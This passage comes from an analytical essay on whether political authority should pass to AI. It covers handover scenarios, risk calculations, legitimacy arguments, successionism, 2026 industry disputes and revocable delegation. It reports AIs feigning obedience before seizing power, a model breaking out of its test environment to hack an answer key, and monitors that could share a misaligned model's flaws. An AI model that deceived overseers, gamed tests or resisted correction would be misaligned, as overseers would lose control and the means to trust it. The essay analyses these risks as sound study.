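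This is a good argument for extending machine authority one job at a time, but a weaker one for handing over a government. Almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad, but people disagree about what a good tax system would achieve, so governments have no equivalent of crashes per mile. A manufacturer can also recall a faulty car, whereas people who hand over a government may be unable to take it back. And an AI with goals of its own might have a reason to behave well until people trust it and then behave badly, which a car does not. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the AIs that eventually seize power spend months pretending to be obedient. A clean record shows how a system behaves while people can still correct it, but before giving up that power they would also need to know how it would behave afterwards.

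### The argument that the alternatives are worse

Supporters also compare AI rule with the alternatives. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, imagines an arms race towards superintelligence that is about to become a world war. Leaders might then put AIs in charge of research, diplomacy and military strategy because the AIs were more capable. AIs might also make a peace agreement enforceable. The United States and China cannot rely on each other's promises to permanently respect sovereignty, but they might both rely on AIs trained to keep such a promise.

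*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) takes this hope further, suggesting that a dangerous race might slow down within weeks of a handover. AIs may be better negotiators than people, and they might trust one another because they could inspect each other's code. One reader objected that the point about inspecting code relies on an older idea of AI. Developers now create their systems through training, and an AI cannot read its own workings, just as people cannot read their own neurons.

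Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they give AIs enough power to take over the world if the AIs tried. They hand over decisions when AIs in practice decide the important questions, even if humans still sign the documents. He compares the humans to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind.

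Kokotajlo expects powerful people to trust AI too early but let it make decisions too late. The world would then risk an AI takeover without getting better government, while officials insisted on a "human in the loop" who mostly got in the way. This is a strong argument for handing over decisions if the risk has already been taken, though Kokotajlo himself is not certain of it. He points out that an honest and obedient AI might still have different values from the people it served, much as a trustworthy chief executive can take a charity in a direction its board dislikes.

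Competition may lead people to hand authority to AI whether or not they want to. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* starts from the claim that as AIs improve, organisations that refuse to defer to them will fall behind, and that sufficiently capable systems will become impossible to control anyway. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, writes that it is "easy to be against handoff in principle", but that for decades the organisations that handed over the most to machines have done best. These claims explain why a handover might happen, but they justify one only if nobody can change the conditions of the competition, for instance by treaty.

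Human rule could also become much worse than it is now. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% or so chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Most of the risk involves a head of government. A reader who took the figure seriously might well prefer a kind machine to a human dictator. But if AIs do what their controllers intend, power can pass to a machine only if those controllers choose to give it up.

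### The handover in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out a detailed plan that ends with a handover of authority to AI. Kokotajlo and his five co-authors expect the current race between AI companies to end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In Plan A, the scenario they recommend, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A*, explains that the agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two governments therefore take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones.

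Under the plan, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the years in between as a cautious decade for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while keeping the whole process reversible.

The reversible period ends with the handover, as the scenario moves from "AI Alignment Is Now a Science" in 2038 to "Passing the Torch to AIs" in 2040. The AI Futures Project describes Plan A's policies as a recommendation and their later effects as a prediction, so it is hard to tell whether the authors want a handover or only expect one. One of them was more direct in an online discussion of *AI 2040*, writing that "in practice we should mostly be handing off to the AIs" by that stage. The author reasoned that the AIs might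 be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all the remaining problems, but conceded that making them so competent may be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

In his essay, Alexander asks people to imagine an AI they have already found trustworthy, and Plan A tries to explain how they might get one. It is more persuasive about the preparation than about the handover itself. Experts might become confident within two years that a handover was wise, but most of the world's people could hardly understand the question in that time, let alone agree. International regulators would probably also have to run the process, leaving individual countries little freedom to decide how much authority AI should have over them.

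### An illustrative calculation

Nobody knows how likely a handover is to go wrong, but an invented example shows which quantities matter most. Suppose that human government causes avoidable losses of *h* = 10 units a year, through wars, crime, bad policy and so on, and that good AI government would reduce them to *a* = 4. The good government lasts *T* = 50 years. There is a probability *p* that people have wrongly judged the AI safe, in which case they cannot remove it and suffer an additional loss of *L* = 10,000. On average, handover does better than human rule if

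(1 − *p*) × *T* × (*h* − *a*) > *p* × *L*

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. With these numbers, a successful handover saves 50 × 6 = 300 units, so the condition becomes 300 × (1 − *p*) > 10,000 × *p*. It holds if *p* is below 300 ÷ 10,300, or about 2.9%, so people would have to be more than 97% sure of the AI before handing over authority.

This changes a lot if people can take the power back. Suppose people who discover their mistake have some chance of removing the AI, and lose only 200 units if they succeed.

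| Chance of removing a bad AI | Average loss from a bad AI | Handover is better if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5,100 | 5.6% |
| 90% | 1,180 | 20% |
| 99% | 298 | 50% |
| 100% | 200 | 60% |

A 50% chance of being able to remove a harmful AI does not help much, because the remaining disasters still dominate the average outcome. Removal has to be very reliable before people can safely be careless about which AI they put in charge. An AI capable of deceiving its examiners about its goals would probably also be good at preventing its removal, so the two safeguards are likely to fail together.

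A supporter of handover could object that human rule has its own chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance is 10%, and the catastrophe would bring the same additional loss of 10,000 units, the limit on *p* rises from 2.9% to 12.6%. If it is 50%, the limit is about 51%. Different estimates of this chance explain much of the disagreement. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him. Someone who believes that could reasonably accept a very risky handover. But the same handover might look reckless compared with other alternatives to the race, such as Plan A's slower development or Mowshowitz's proposal not to build superintelligence at all.

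Supporters could also object that 50 years is too short, because good AI government might last for centuries. Setting *T* to 500 years raises the limit to 23%. But a bad AI ruler would last just as long, so it seems fair to make the loss from a bad AI ten times as large too, which brings the limit back to 2.9%.

Finally, the example gives no weight to self-government. If people valued governing themselves at six units a year, losing that would cancel the whole benefit of better government, and no AI would be safe enough to justify a handover. The disagreement about step 2 is over how large this value is, and better testing would not resolve it.

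### Checking the machine and taking power back

Many opponents think *p* is nowhere near 3%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that if developers built one with anything like today's understanding, the expected result would be human extinction. Kokotajlo's interview gives a recent example of unwanted behaviour, in which an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. The model was trying to cheat on a test rather than gain power over people, but its behaviour shows that training can produce a determined pursuit of something developers never intended.

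Trials alone could not bring *p* down far enough. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 2.9%, a tester needs about a hundred independent trials without a failure. Testers can easily run that many with a fleet of cars, but humanity can hand itself over to an AI only once. Trials in a hundred towns would be a poor substitute, because an AI running a town would know that the national government could still switch it off. People would probably need a way to read an AI's goals directly, as well as watching what it did.

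Alexander can accept all of this, since his proposal applies only to an AI that people have found to be fully aligned. But that condition makes his conclusion less useful to anyone who has to act before such proof exists. Redwood Research more practically advises deferring to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research and strategy. One reader of Kokotajlo's post said a full transfer of decisions would require AIs that are wise even on questions whose answers are hard to check, genuinely try to do what people want, and don't seek power for themselves. The reader suspected that power-seeking might be the smaller problem in practice, since an entirely loyal AI could still give bad advice that nobody recognised as bad.

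People also object that they could not undo a handover. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* replies that AIs might return decisions to humans after a dangerous period, and that this is likely enough to justify keeping human institutions intact. A reader answered that institutions can continue to exist while the people in them forget how to govern. Officials who only review an AI's proposals get no practice devising plans or deciding under pressure. If the AI performs well, nothing exposes this loss of skill, and paying people to stay ready looks increasingly wasteful.

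If the reader is right, the chance of removal shown in the table falls every year that AI government succeeds. Fifty years of excellent service would leave people less able to cope if the AI then went wrong. Maintaining human competence might slow the decline, but it would mean letting people keep making some important decisions that the AI would have made better.

### Being right and being in charge

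Even if people could check the machine and its judgement was better than theirs, the philosopher David Estlund would still deny that this gave it a right to rule. Danaher modelled his own argument on Estlund's objection to rule by experts. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund grants that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others do. But he thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that knowing better gives them authority over others.

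Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so no group can claim power simply because it is wise. They would surely disagree about AI as well. A devout Catholic and a secular liberal, both reasonable, might differ over whether a company in San Francisco had trained good moral judgement into its model. Estlund adds that a well-educated elite may have unidentified biases that do more harm than its education does good. An AI could have such biases too.

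Alexander's comparison with other services does not answer this objection. Nobody asks what gives a plumber authority, because customers can send him away. Governments also put people in prison and take their money whether or not they agree, and Estlund thinks this power to compel needs a special justification.

Estlund's own book suggests a better reply. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. Estlund argues that the passenger is under her authority even if he refuses to accept it, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. If an arms race were about to kill everyone and only an AI could stop it, refusing to obey the AI might be wrong in the same way. But the attendant's authority ends when the rescuers arrive, so her case would support giving an AI emergency powers with an expiry date, but not permanent rule.

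### Who has agreed, and who supports it

Most people have not consented to a handover. Supporters can point out that hardly anyone consented to the state they were born into either, but people born into a democracy can help to change its government. According to Rodriguez's introduction to an earlier interview with Kokotajlo, he hopes democratic processes will decide, before any handover, which values superintelligent AIs should have. This would make the AI's initial goals more legitimate, though only for the generation that chose them.

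Polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but most of the questions are not about handing it authority. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The range partly reflects differences in wording. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. A person could hold that opinion because of jobs or electricity prices without ever having thought about government by machines.

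A survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which is closer to the question, asked just over 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that they did not find these futures desirable, and Williams refers to her article when he calls handover extremely unpopular with the public. The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to base a handover on consent. It is weaker evidence of what people would choose if they believed the alternative was war or dictatorship, as many supporters of handover do.

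Evidence about the views of AI researchers is weaker. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of handoverism, and a higher share of people in core roles at those companies. She based the estimate on conversations in San Francisco, where she had moved three weeks before publishing it, and did not use a random sample. It also combines people who welcome AI rule with people who are resigned to it. Williams repeats her figure, so his article does not confirm it. He adds that support for handover is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and has many members in AI safety.

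Some prominent researchers reject the idea. Mowshowitz names Jan Leike of Anthropic, who denies that there is a silent consensus in favour of handover, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wants humans to keep control with the help of AI monitoring. Their statements show that researchers at the laboratories are divided, but not how many are on each side. Until a proper survey separates what researchers want from what they expect, the safest conclusion is that handover has substantial support among the people building AI, but perhaps not majority support.

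### Successionism

Successionists defend AI rule without claiming it would serve people. Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety opposes this view. Teslo agrees that it seems uncommon, though she has overheard people in San Francisco say that all humans could disappear if something better took their place.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an early version of this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to work for people for a while and then, like grown children, go their own way while humanity faded away. He thought little would be lost, because the machines would carry human culture further than human bodies could.

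Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error method of training called reinforcement learning, argues that succession is inevitable. He set out his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

- No single authority speaks for humanity or can decide how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
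- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton adds that people can choose to see their successors as offspring to be proud of or as alien invaders. The last of the four premises is the weakest. Intelligence helps in gaining power, but physicists do not generally govern countries, and people have some control over what they connect intelligent machines to. Even if all four premises were true, they would show that succession will happen, not that it will be good.

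Ginevra Lily Davis finds meaning in the succession of humans by AI. In her essay *The Silicon Man*, which Teslo quotes, she writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans may be an intermediary step, a "bootloader", which is a small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. Teslo says that Elon Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight the successionism of Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Musk now says that if superintelligence reached other stars, that would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Parekh counts him as merely resigned to this future.

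Evolution has no aims, so the fact that humans could produce machines does not make this their purpose. The more serious case for letting machines succeed humans is that intelligence, knowledge or happiness has the same value wherever it occurs, and that preferring humans is mere prejudice. This argument requires the successors to have experiences of some kind, since otherwise there might be nobody to enjoy what they achieved. Even if they had experiences and each mattered as much as a person, it would not follow that they were entitled to replace humans. People already matter equally, and nobody thinks this entitles a happier or cleverer family to replace its neighbours.

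## The position that AI may do tasks but not govern

Most leaders of large AI companies who speak publicly about handover reject it. They want AI to drive cars, design medicines and write software with less and less human help, but they say people must keep political authority. If this works, people could get most of the benefits that supporters of handover promise without a machine ruler, and nobody would need to halt AI research. In autumn 2026 the companies argued in public over which of them were sincere about keeping political authority with people.

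### The dispute of autumn 2026

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, lectured on the subject at Harvard in October. In November he adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's. The title refers to a belief within the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience, "I despise the silent consensus," and said researchers largely agree that AI will become better suited than people to running companies and governing bodies. He thought they shared this belief because it seemed inevitable to them, not because they liked it.

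Ball argued that believers in the consensus expect AI to displace people sooner than it will. He said that if someone who held this view five or ten years ago had heard what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, but it is weaker evidence about who will be in charge, because a country could have full employment and still leave its most important decisions to AI. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go "out the window".

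On 25 November, Mills reported on the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should. She cited anonymous people familiar with internal discussions. She called the view common inside Anthropic but did not say how many employees held it. She also described an old company slide that became public in a court case and presented a "utopia ruled by god in a box" as the future Anthropic hoped for. Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

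Leaders of rival companies had already spoken in favour of human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro reports that Altman had told the United Nations Security Council in September that increasingly autonomous systems could make decisions people no longer understood or controlled.

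Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he added that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. On this view, even an efficient and perfectly safe AI government would be wrong, because it would not be legitimate. Amodei accepts step 2 of the argument against machine domination and rejects Scott Alexander's view that government is a service like any other.

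Press reports attribute the phrase "terrible idea" to both Amodei and his rival Altman, and both attributions appear to be correct. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, and Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* both quote it from Amodei's post, where it refers to handing governance to AI. Castro reports that Altman had used it earlier in November, at a *New York Times* conference, about the similar prospect of gradually handing society's future to AI.

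Amodei thought the apparent disagreement was mostly marketing. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused other chief executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, sided with him against the slogans, while Axios stood by its story. Amodei had a point, since all of these companies sell systems that do longer and more complicated jobs on their own. But the criticism applies to Anthropic too, and every company involved had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Some AI leaders privately worried that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash, and Anthropic had sold its shares to the public only the week before.

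### Amodei's earlier remarks

Williams does not believe Amodei's denial, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz disagrees about Amodei himself, having found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Amodei pointed to his many essays in favour of democratic control, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, four of which the Axios report had listed.

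In February 2026 he said that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. This fits his distinction between doing tasks and governing well enough, though taken alone it sounds like support for handover. A machine that drives an ambulance or checks a scan for tumours is doing a task, and a hospital can stop using it. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

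His remarks on weapons are harder to reconcile with this position. He argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used them first. A weapon performs a task, but choosing whom to kill is one of the gravest powers a state has. A government that could recall such weapons would still be delegating that power, although in a fast war it might not have time to recall them.

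He said in 2024 that AI systems might come to lead scientific research, "ordering humans" around. This is authority over people, though not political authority. Scientists could resign, but if every good laboratory worked this way, they would have no good alternative. Republican philosophers such as Pettit object to domination by employers as well as by governments, so banning only AI government would not satisfy them.

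The strongest evidence for Williams comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. Deciding who gets what is a central part of politics, so this would be government by AI. But Amodei offered it only as one possibility, and suggested that the AIs' judgement could derive from human values. The passage shows that he drew the line less firmly in 2024 than he does now, rather than that he secretly wants a handover.

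In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI, makes a different complaint, which is that nobody voted for companies to build machines that would replace people, and nobody would if they had the chance. Voters did not approve the car or the internet in advance either, so the lack of a vote is not decisive. But it matters more for AI, because Amodei himself expects AI to change society far more than those inventions did. If self-determination rules out letting an AI govern without people's consent, it seems odd to let a few companies decide without that consent how soon such an AI will exist.

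### What would keep delegation revocable

Company leaders have mostly stated their position in slogans, as Amodei complained, but there is a stronger version of it. People can delegate almost any job to a machine, however important, provided that they can take the job back. This takes at least four things:

- a legal right to withdraw the job from the machine
- enough understanding to know when to withdraw it
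- people, or another system, able to do the work instead
- a machine that does not resist withdrawal or hide its mistakes

A law can give people authority over AI without ensuring that they can exercise it. Ball recognises this problem in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the first post of a blog on how to restructure free society while preserving individual rights and agency. The post begins with James Madison, one of the framers of the United States Constitution, asking whether it was enough to trust "parchment barriers" against "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison thought that written limits were not enough, and that each branch of government also needed the means and the motive to resist the others. By the same reasoning, a law that gives people the final word over AI needs institutions that can still function when people overrule the AI.

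Amodei's own examples fit this version of the position. People set the purposes of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, and they can at least partly check the results. A regulator can test a new drug without understanding how an AI thought of it. Amodei called his view of such automation mixed. He thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases and expects it to save many lives, but he would accept limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI with too little human supervision. He would also accept that companies might need to slow or stop some deployments so that people can adapt to losing their jobs.

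Only the first limit has much to do with machine domination. Mass unemployment could be terrible even under an entirely human government. It might also weaken people's control over AI, since workers can resist those in power by striking, but Amodei's stated reason is the disruption itself.

For the fourth condition, Anthropic relies partly on how it trains its model, Claude. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from Claude. In it, the company asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI, generally above even its other ethical values. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct it. Claude may still object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie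 to its overseers, sabotage their work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid being retrained or shut down.

This is a promising approach, because people who have trusted a machine too much still have a choice if it never resists correction. But a company cannot be sure that training produced the intended disposition, and Sparrow thinks internal restraints of this kind are insufficient for freedom. The constitution ties this priority to the current period of AI development. It says Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust grows, but it describes irrevocable grants of high-stakes power as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution and should be avoided now where possible.

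Those words postpone a handover but do not rule it out. Amodei's November reply is stricter, because an objection based on legitimacy still applies once the machines become trustworthy. Anthropic could reconcile the two by saying that only a democratic decision could authorise a handover. Supporters of a handover could accept that condition too, and the two sides would then disagree mainly about when to ask voters and how voters should answer.

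### A ministry automates its work

It can be hard to tell when delegation ends. In an invented example, a ministry receives 2,000 applications a year from towns that want money for flood defences. Its 40 officials each decide 50 of them. The ministry then automates the work in three stages.

At first, an AI system advises officials. They form their own view of each application before reading its recommendation, and they depart from that recommendation in 300 cases a year. Later, the system drafts the decisions and officials sign or amend them, changing only 40 a year. Because signing is quicker than deciding, the ministry does not replace people who leave, and its staff falls to 12. Finally, the system makes the decisions itself, and four officials hear appeals.

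| Stage | Officials | AI recommendations or decisions that officials change each year | Applications officials could decide without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Drafting | 12 | 40 | 600 |
| Decisions | 4 | 10, on appeal | 200 |

Much of the authority may pass to the system before the last stage, when the law changes to give it the power to decide. When officials start signing drafts, the number of changes falls from 300 to 40. The system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped looking closely. The ministry could find out by asking them to decide a sample of applications without seeing the drafts. If they still disagreed with the system in 15% of cases while changing only 2% of the drafts, they would be signing about 260 decisions a year that they would not have made themselves. Experiments on human reviewers give some idea of how often this happens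 in real offices.

The last column shows a second loss. At the drafting stage the minister can still order the system shut off, but 1,400 towns a year would then get no decision, which gives her a strong reason to tolerate a system she distrusts. Buying a different system would solve the problem if it did not share the first one's faults.

A minister can give up control over individual grants and still control policy. Someone has to decide whether the money should protect the most lives or the most valuable property. If the minister makes that choice and can check that the system follows it, even the third stage may be delegation. Tax offices already use software to calculate what millions of people owe, but the software doesn't set the tax rates. But a system that only gave advice could have great political power if it advised on the choice between lives and property and nobody in the ministry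 could judge its advice. Whether a system advises, drafts or decides is therefore a poor guide to how much authority has passed to it. The subject of the advice and whether anyone could sensibly reject it matter more.

Even at the third stage, the ministry could recover by hiring and training 36 people, perhaps over two or three difficult years, so the AI's power is hard to withdraw but not irrevocable. Recovery would be much harder if every other ministry had also reached that stage, and if parliament's researchers, the national auditor and the universities that train officials all depended on similar systems. Each minister could truthfully say that her own department could take its work back, assuming it could borrow skilled people from elsewhere.

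This suggests a law requiring ministries to prove regularly that they can do a certain share of their work without AI. Such a law seems more practical than a ban on AI government, which a ministry could evade by having a human sign every letter. The flood ministry would need 20 officials instead of four to be able to decide half its applications without AI. It is uncertain whether voters would pay five times as many salaries for work that a machine does better, and their choice would show how much they value being in charge.

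### When the task is building the next AI

AI research is the hardest case for the distinction between tasks and government. Writing software is a task that Amodei lists as suitable for automation. But some software trains the next AI model, and whoever decides how to train it shapes the values and abilities of a system that millions of people may soon depend on. If AI systems made those decisions without effective human supervision, people could lose control of AI even if no government had given it power. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a cycle in which AI builds better AI, a modern form of Good's intelligence explosion.

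Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has warned about this kind of handoff inside the leading AI companies. According to Mowshowitz, it wants the government to quickly get a much better view of the situation through reports on how much of the research cycle companies have automated. The cycle consists of proposing an experiment, writing the code, running it, interpreting the result and deciding what to try next. A company could pass through the same three stages as the flood ministry in a few months, and outsiders would know little about it unless the company told them.

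In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, 凤凰网 reports. According to The Straits Times, the figure was above 90% by September. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, Claude went from writing about four lines for every human line to about nine. This does not mean that Claude made 90% of the decisions, since engineers can design software without writing the code themselves. But each engineer has more machine-written code to understand, and an engineer who stops understanding it can no longer tell whether it does what the company wants.

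Anthropic sets its limit here. Early in November it said that it would not be safe for Claude to build the next frontier models on its own without meaningful human oversight and understanding. Wang is also worried, and finds it hard to imagine people controlling unrestrained recursive self-improvement. But a company under pressure might call its oversight "meaningful" as long as a person approved each training run, just as the ministry could point to its signatures.

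Reports to government would therefore need to cover more than the share of code that AI writes. They could include which decisions people still make, how often people reject the AI's proposals and whether staff could continue without it. Someone outside the company would also have to check the reports. Amodei concedes the general point in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", as the commentator Brittney Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He also writes in the essay that recursive self-improvement is already happening across the industry, including at Anthropic.

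### Is there a stable middle position?

Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no real plan. He accepts that people will leave some decisions to AI, as he does when he uses Claude to write code, and he considers the Axios report's account of Anthropic uncharitable at best. But he argues that every alternative to handover he has seen, apart from not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most company leaders know that a handover would be deeply unwelcome, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that wiser AIs will help find an answer.

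Competition is one reason to expect instability. Suppose that a company takes five months to build a new model and that careful human review adds another month. Over five years the company produces 10 models, while a rival that skips the review produces 12. The careful company might survive that gap. Now suppose that AI cuts the building time to one month but human review still takes a month. The careful company produces 30 models in five years and its rival produces 60. The better AI becomes at research, the more output a company loses by keeping people involved, even though the review takes as long as before.

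Barak, the OpenAI researcher who wants AI to monitor other AI, offers the most direct reply. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. People would then not have to check everything themselves, so in the example the month of review might shrink along with the month of building.

Much depends on whether the monitoring systems are trustworthy. If a misaligned model trained its own monitor, or if both had the same flaw, the monitor would make people more confident without giving them control. If people could not understand the monitors' reports, they would be relying on one group of AIs to govern another. This might still count as delegation if people could replace the monitors, but only in a weak sense.

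According to Mowshowitz, Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the current path, and his approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, which he does not know how to set or enforce. Both think that the present race ends badly and that someone must restrain it. Barak hopes that with enough restraint people could keep control of very powerful AI, while Mowshowitz sees no way to do so once AI is superintelligent.

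Mowshowitz says only that he knows of no stable plan, which is weak evidence that none exists because people have been thinking seriously about the problem for only a short time. A ban on superintelligence may not be stable either, because competition would tempt companies and countries to break it. If governments could enforce a ban, they could perhaps also enforce a cap, or a rule that no company may train a model its staff do not understand. A ban would be easier to define and would leave companies less room to argue that they were complying. A cap would let people keep benefiting from better AI, but regulators would have to measure progress accurately and keep adjusting the limit.

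A common rule would also remove much of the penalty for being careful, because both companies in the example would have to take the extra month. Some people in the industry might welcome it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo says some people building AI in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves.

A rule that AI may do tasks but not govern would have to come soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that in the several years the United States Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. He wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, so by his own account the institutions that must enforce this limit are much slower than the companies approaching it.

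## How the scenario is used to justify limits on AI now

Nobody yet lives under a government of machines, so people who want to limit AI today have to explain why a future danger creates a present duty. They do so in four ways:

- Precaution: people could never undo the loss, so they should act before they know how likely it is.
- Path dependence: habits and institutions of deferring to machines form early and are hard to change later.
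- Principle: no mere thing should ever rule people, whatever the odds.
- Shared remedy: rules that guard against machine rule also reduce harms that AI causes already.

Most campaigners use several of these arguments at once, but each needs different evidence and supports different rules. For example, someone convinced that machines could never rule anyone would have to give up the argument from precaution, but could keep most of the rules based on the shared remedy.

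### A loss that nobody could undo

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments endorsed precaution in environmental policy, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The philosopher Hans Jonas had already applied similar reasoning to technology in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He held that people must act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth, and that they should give more weight to gloomy forecasts than to hopeful ones. A population of well-kept human pets might survive for ever without living the "genuine" human life that Jonas wanted to protect.

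Machine domination is irreversible by definition, which strengthens the argument for limiting AI now. But the argument holds only if the danger is real, the proposed limit would reduce it, and the limit would not risk something just as bad. On the last point, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strict precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including caution, because all of them carry some risk. If AI research were halted, patients might die whom AI would have helped to cure, and those deaths would also be irreversible. A halt might also let the least scrupulous government build superintelligence first.

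A workable version of the argument compares risks instead of rejecting them all. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, an essay in favour of a ban, argues that people should wait to build superintelligence until the risks of everyone dying and of losing control over the future are both very low. The essay's standard is "Not zero, but far lower than it is now".

Anyone who argues from precaution must also explain why the limit should come now. Suppose that legislators need four years to pass a law and bring it into force, and that clear signs of danger would appear two years before people lost control. If legislators waited for the signs, the law would take effect two years after control was lost. If the signs came six years ahead, legislators could safely wait. So someone who expects plenty of warning can accept precaution and still oppose a law today, while someone who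 believes in Good's intelligence explosion will expect very little warning.

The best-known precautionary text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, released on 22 October 2025. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

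The statement's signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports going ahead. The statement contains no argument, but a paragraph of context lists the concerns behind it, which are economic obsolescence, disempowerment, national security risks, possible human extinction, and losses of freedom, dignity and control. Machine rule is only one of several reasons for signing, and someone who worried only about extinction could also sign.

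The two conditions show that the ban is precautionary, because a person who thought that machines must never rule would not offer to lift it after a favourable vote. The second condition also gives some weight to self-determination, since the public could still refuse even if every scientist were satisfied about safety.

The meaning of "controllably" in the statement is unclear. If it means that people must be able to control the finished superintelligence, the statement rules out machine domination, however kind the machine would be. If it means only that developers must keep control of the building process, a carefully planned handover might be acceptable. The scenario in *AI 2040*, in which people hand authority to AI after a decade of cautious research, could then satisfy both conditions if the public agreed.

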